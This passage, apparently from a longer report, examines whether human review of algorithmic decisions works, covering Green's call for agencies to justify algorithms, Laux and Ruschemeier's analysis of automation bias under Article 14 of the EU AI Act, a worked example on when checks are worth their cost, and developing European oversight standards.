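He argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore give agencies a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty or unfair algorithm that the public would otherwise reject, because a person will supposedly correct its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision.

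Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. They would have to explain why it suits the decision, and provide evidence that it improves people's decisions and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. Green would rule out some algorithms, such as those that violate fundamental rights, no matter how good the oversight is.

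The evidence in earlier chapters mostly supports Green's first step. Professional testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, and 90% of bail judges did worse than a formula. The advisers at Georgia State University are probably an exception. Green's proposal allows for such cases, since an agency with good reviewers could demonstrate their value.

Gathering the required evidence could take many cases. Suppose an agency's staff make the wrong decision in 15% of cases, and the agency hopes that an algorithm with human review will reduce this to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 2,000 cases in each group. A national benefits agency could easily collect that many, but a small town might need years. The agency would also have to repeat the test from time to time, in case its reviewers had become less alert.

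A slow approval process also does harm if officials make more mistakes without the algorithm than they would with it. Green's requirement is therefore easier to defend for decisions that can ruin someone's life than for routine paperwork.

### Who must prevent automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias, but they find it unclear who has to prevent it. The Act makes providers responsible for enabling reviewers to remain aware of the bias, but deployers control many of its causes, including workload, training and accountability for mistakes. For example, a software company that puts a warning on the screen still cannot stop a bank from giving each reviewer 400 files a day.

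Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, because a reviewer with the "necessary competence" under Article 26 should know about automation bias. They consider this reading plausible, although Article 26 does not mention the bias. They also worry that providers will treat notifying users as enough, and argue that the law should require measures that work. The Act's emphasis on awareness also leaves out measures, such as lighter workloads, that reduce the bias without raising awareness of it.

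Enforcement would be hard even if responsibility were clear. A single bad decision rarely proves bias, and often nobody knows what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a provider promises that its hiring software will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The software then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. Choosing one more woman would have made the rates equal, so a reviewer might reasonably accept the list. An investigator could not tell from the outcome whether the reviewer had thought about the list or just trusted the software.

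Investigators might learn more from the time stamps in the system's logs, which Laux and Ruschemeier suggest experts could examine for signs of inattention. An average of 1.2 seconds per file would be strong evidence of inattention. A longer average would prove less, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

The Act addresses the risk that reviewers will accept bad output, but not algorithm aversion, which leads people to reject good output. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may therefore design systems that encourage too many corrections. This would harm the deployer and anyone who lost a loan or a job because a reviewer overturned a correct decision.

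### Does the law say how much is enough?

The Act's vagueness has advantages. A rule requiring a person to spend three minutes on every decision would waste attention on overdraft requests and might be too lenient for cancer diagnoses. Laux and Ruschemeier, despite their criticisms, accept that measures fixed in advance for every system could miss important context. A flexible standard lets a deployer copy the Swedish screening trial and assign a second reader only to the riskiest cases.

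But the standard gives no method for calculating the right amount of oversight. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which corresponds roughly to *p* × *L* in the break-even rule. It has no equivalent of *d*, the chance that a reviewer catches an error, or of *c*, the attention cost. Two invented systems show why these missing terms matter. In both, each check costs $2 and false alarms are negligible.

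| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Loss per error | $500 | $500,000 |
| Risk per decision | $5 | $5 |
| Share of errors reviewers catch | 60% | 5% |
| Expected benefit of a check | $3.00 | $0.25 |

The two systems carry the same risk, but checking is worth its cost only for System A. A supervisor who considered risk alone would review both equally and lose $1.75 on each check of System B. Reviewers would have to catch at least 40% of System B's errors for the checks to cover their cost, which is unlikely when errors are so rare. A built-in safeguard, such as a cap on the size of any one transaction, would probably work better. Article 14 allows that choice but provides no method for making it.

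The supervisor can get some of these figures. The Act requires providers to document the accuracy they expect, which gives a first estimate of *p*, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to measure *d*. The loss is also hard to express in money when the harm is discrimination or another violation of rights, and a bank should not expect a court to accept that checking for it cost too much.

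*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways regulators could check compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well the oversight works. Cigna's process might have passed a checklist, since it had qualified reviewers with the authority to reject the software's results. An experiment that planted a few hundred valid claims among the flagged ones would have exposed the problem quickly.

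Official guidance has not yet clarified who must limit a reviewer's workload. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Commission's draft of May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the obligations will come later. The Omnibus expanded that later guidance to include the deployer's duties in Article 26, so the Commission could use it to clarify who is responsible.

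A European standard on human oversight reached the draft stage in September 2026. If the Commission formally recognises the final version, providers that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, describes the standard as applying to every sector and intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It may therefore cover the design of the stop button in more detail than how many files a reviewer should handle in a day.

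The first edition of the standard may also leave known problems unresolved. CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the European standards organisations, decided to speed up their work on the AI Act by skipping the final vote on a draft if the public consultation goes well. In that case, comments from the consultation go into the next version.
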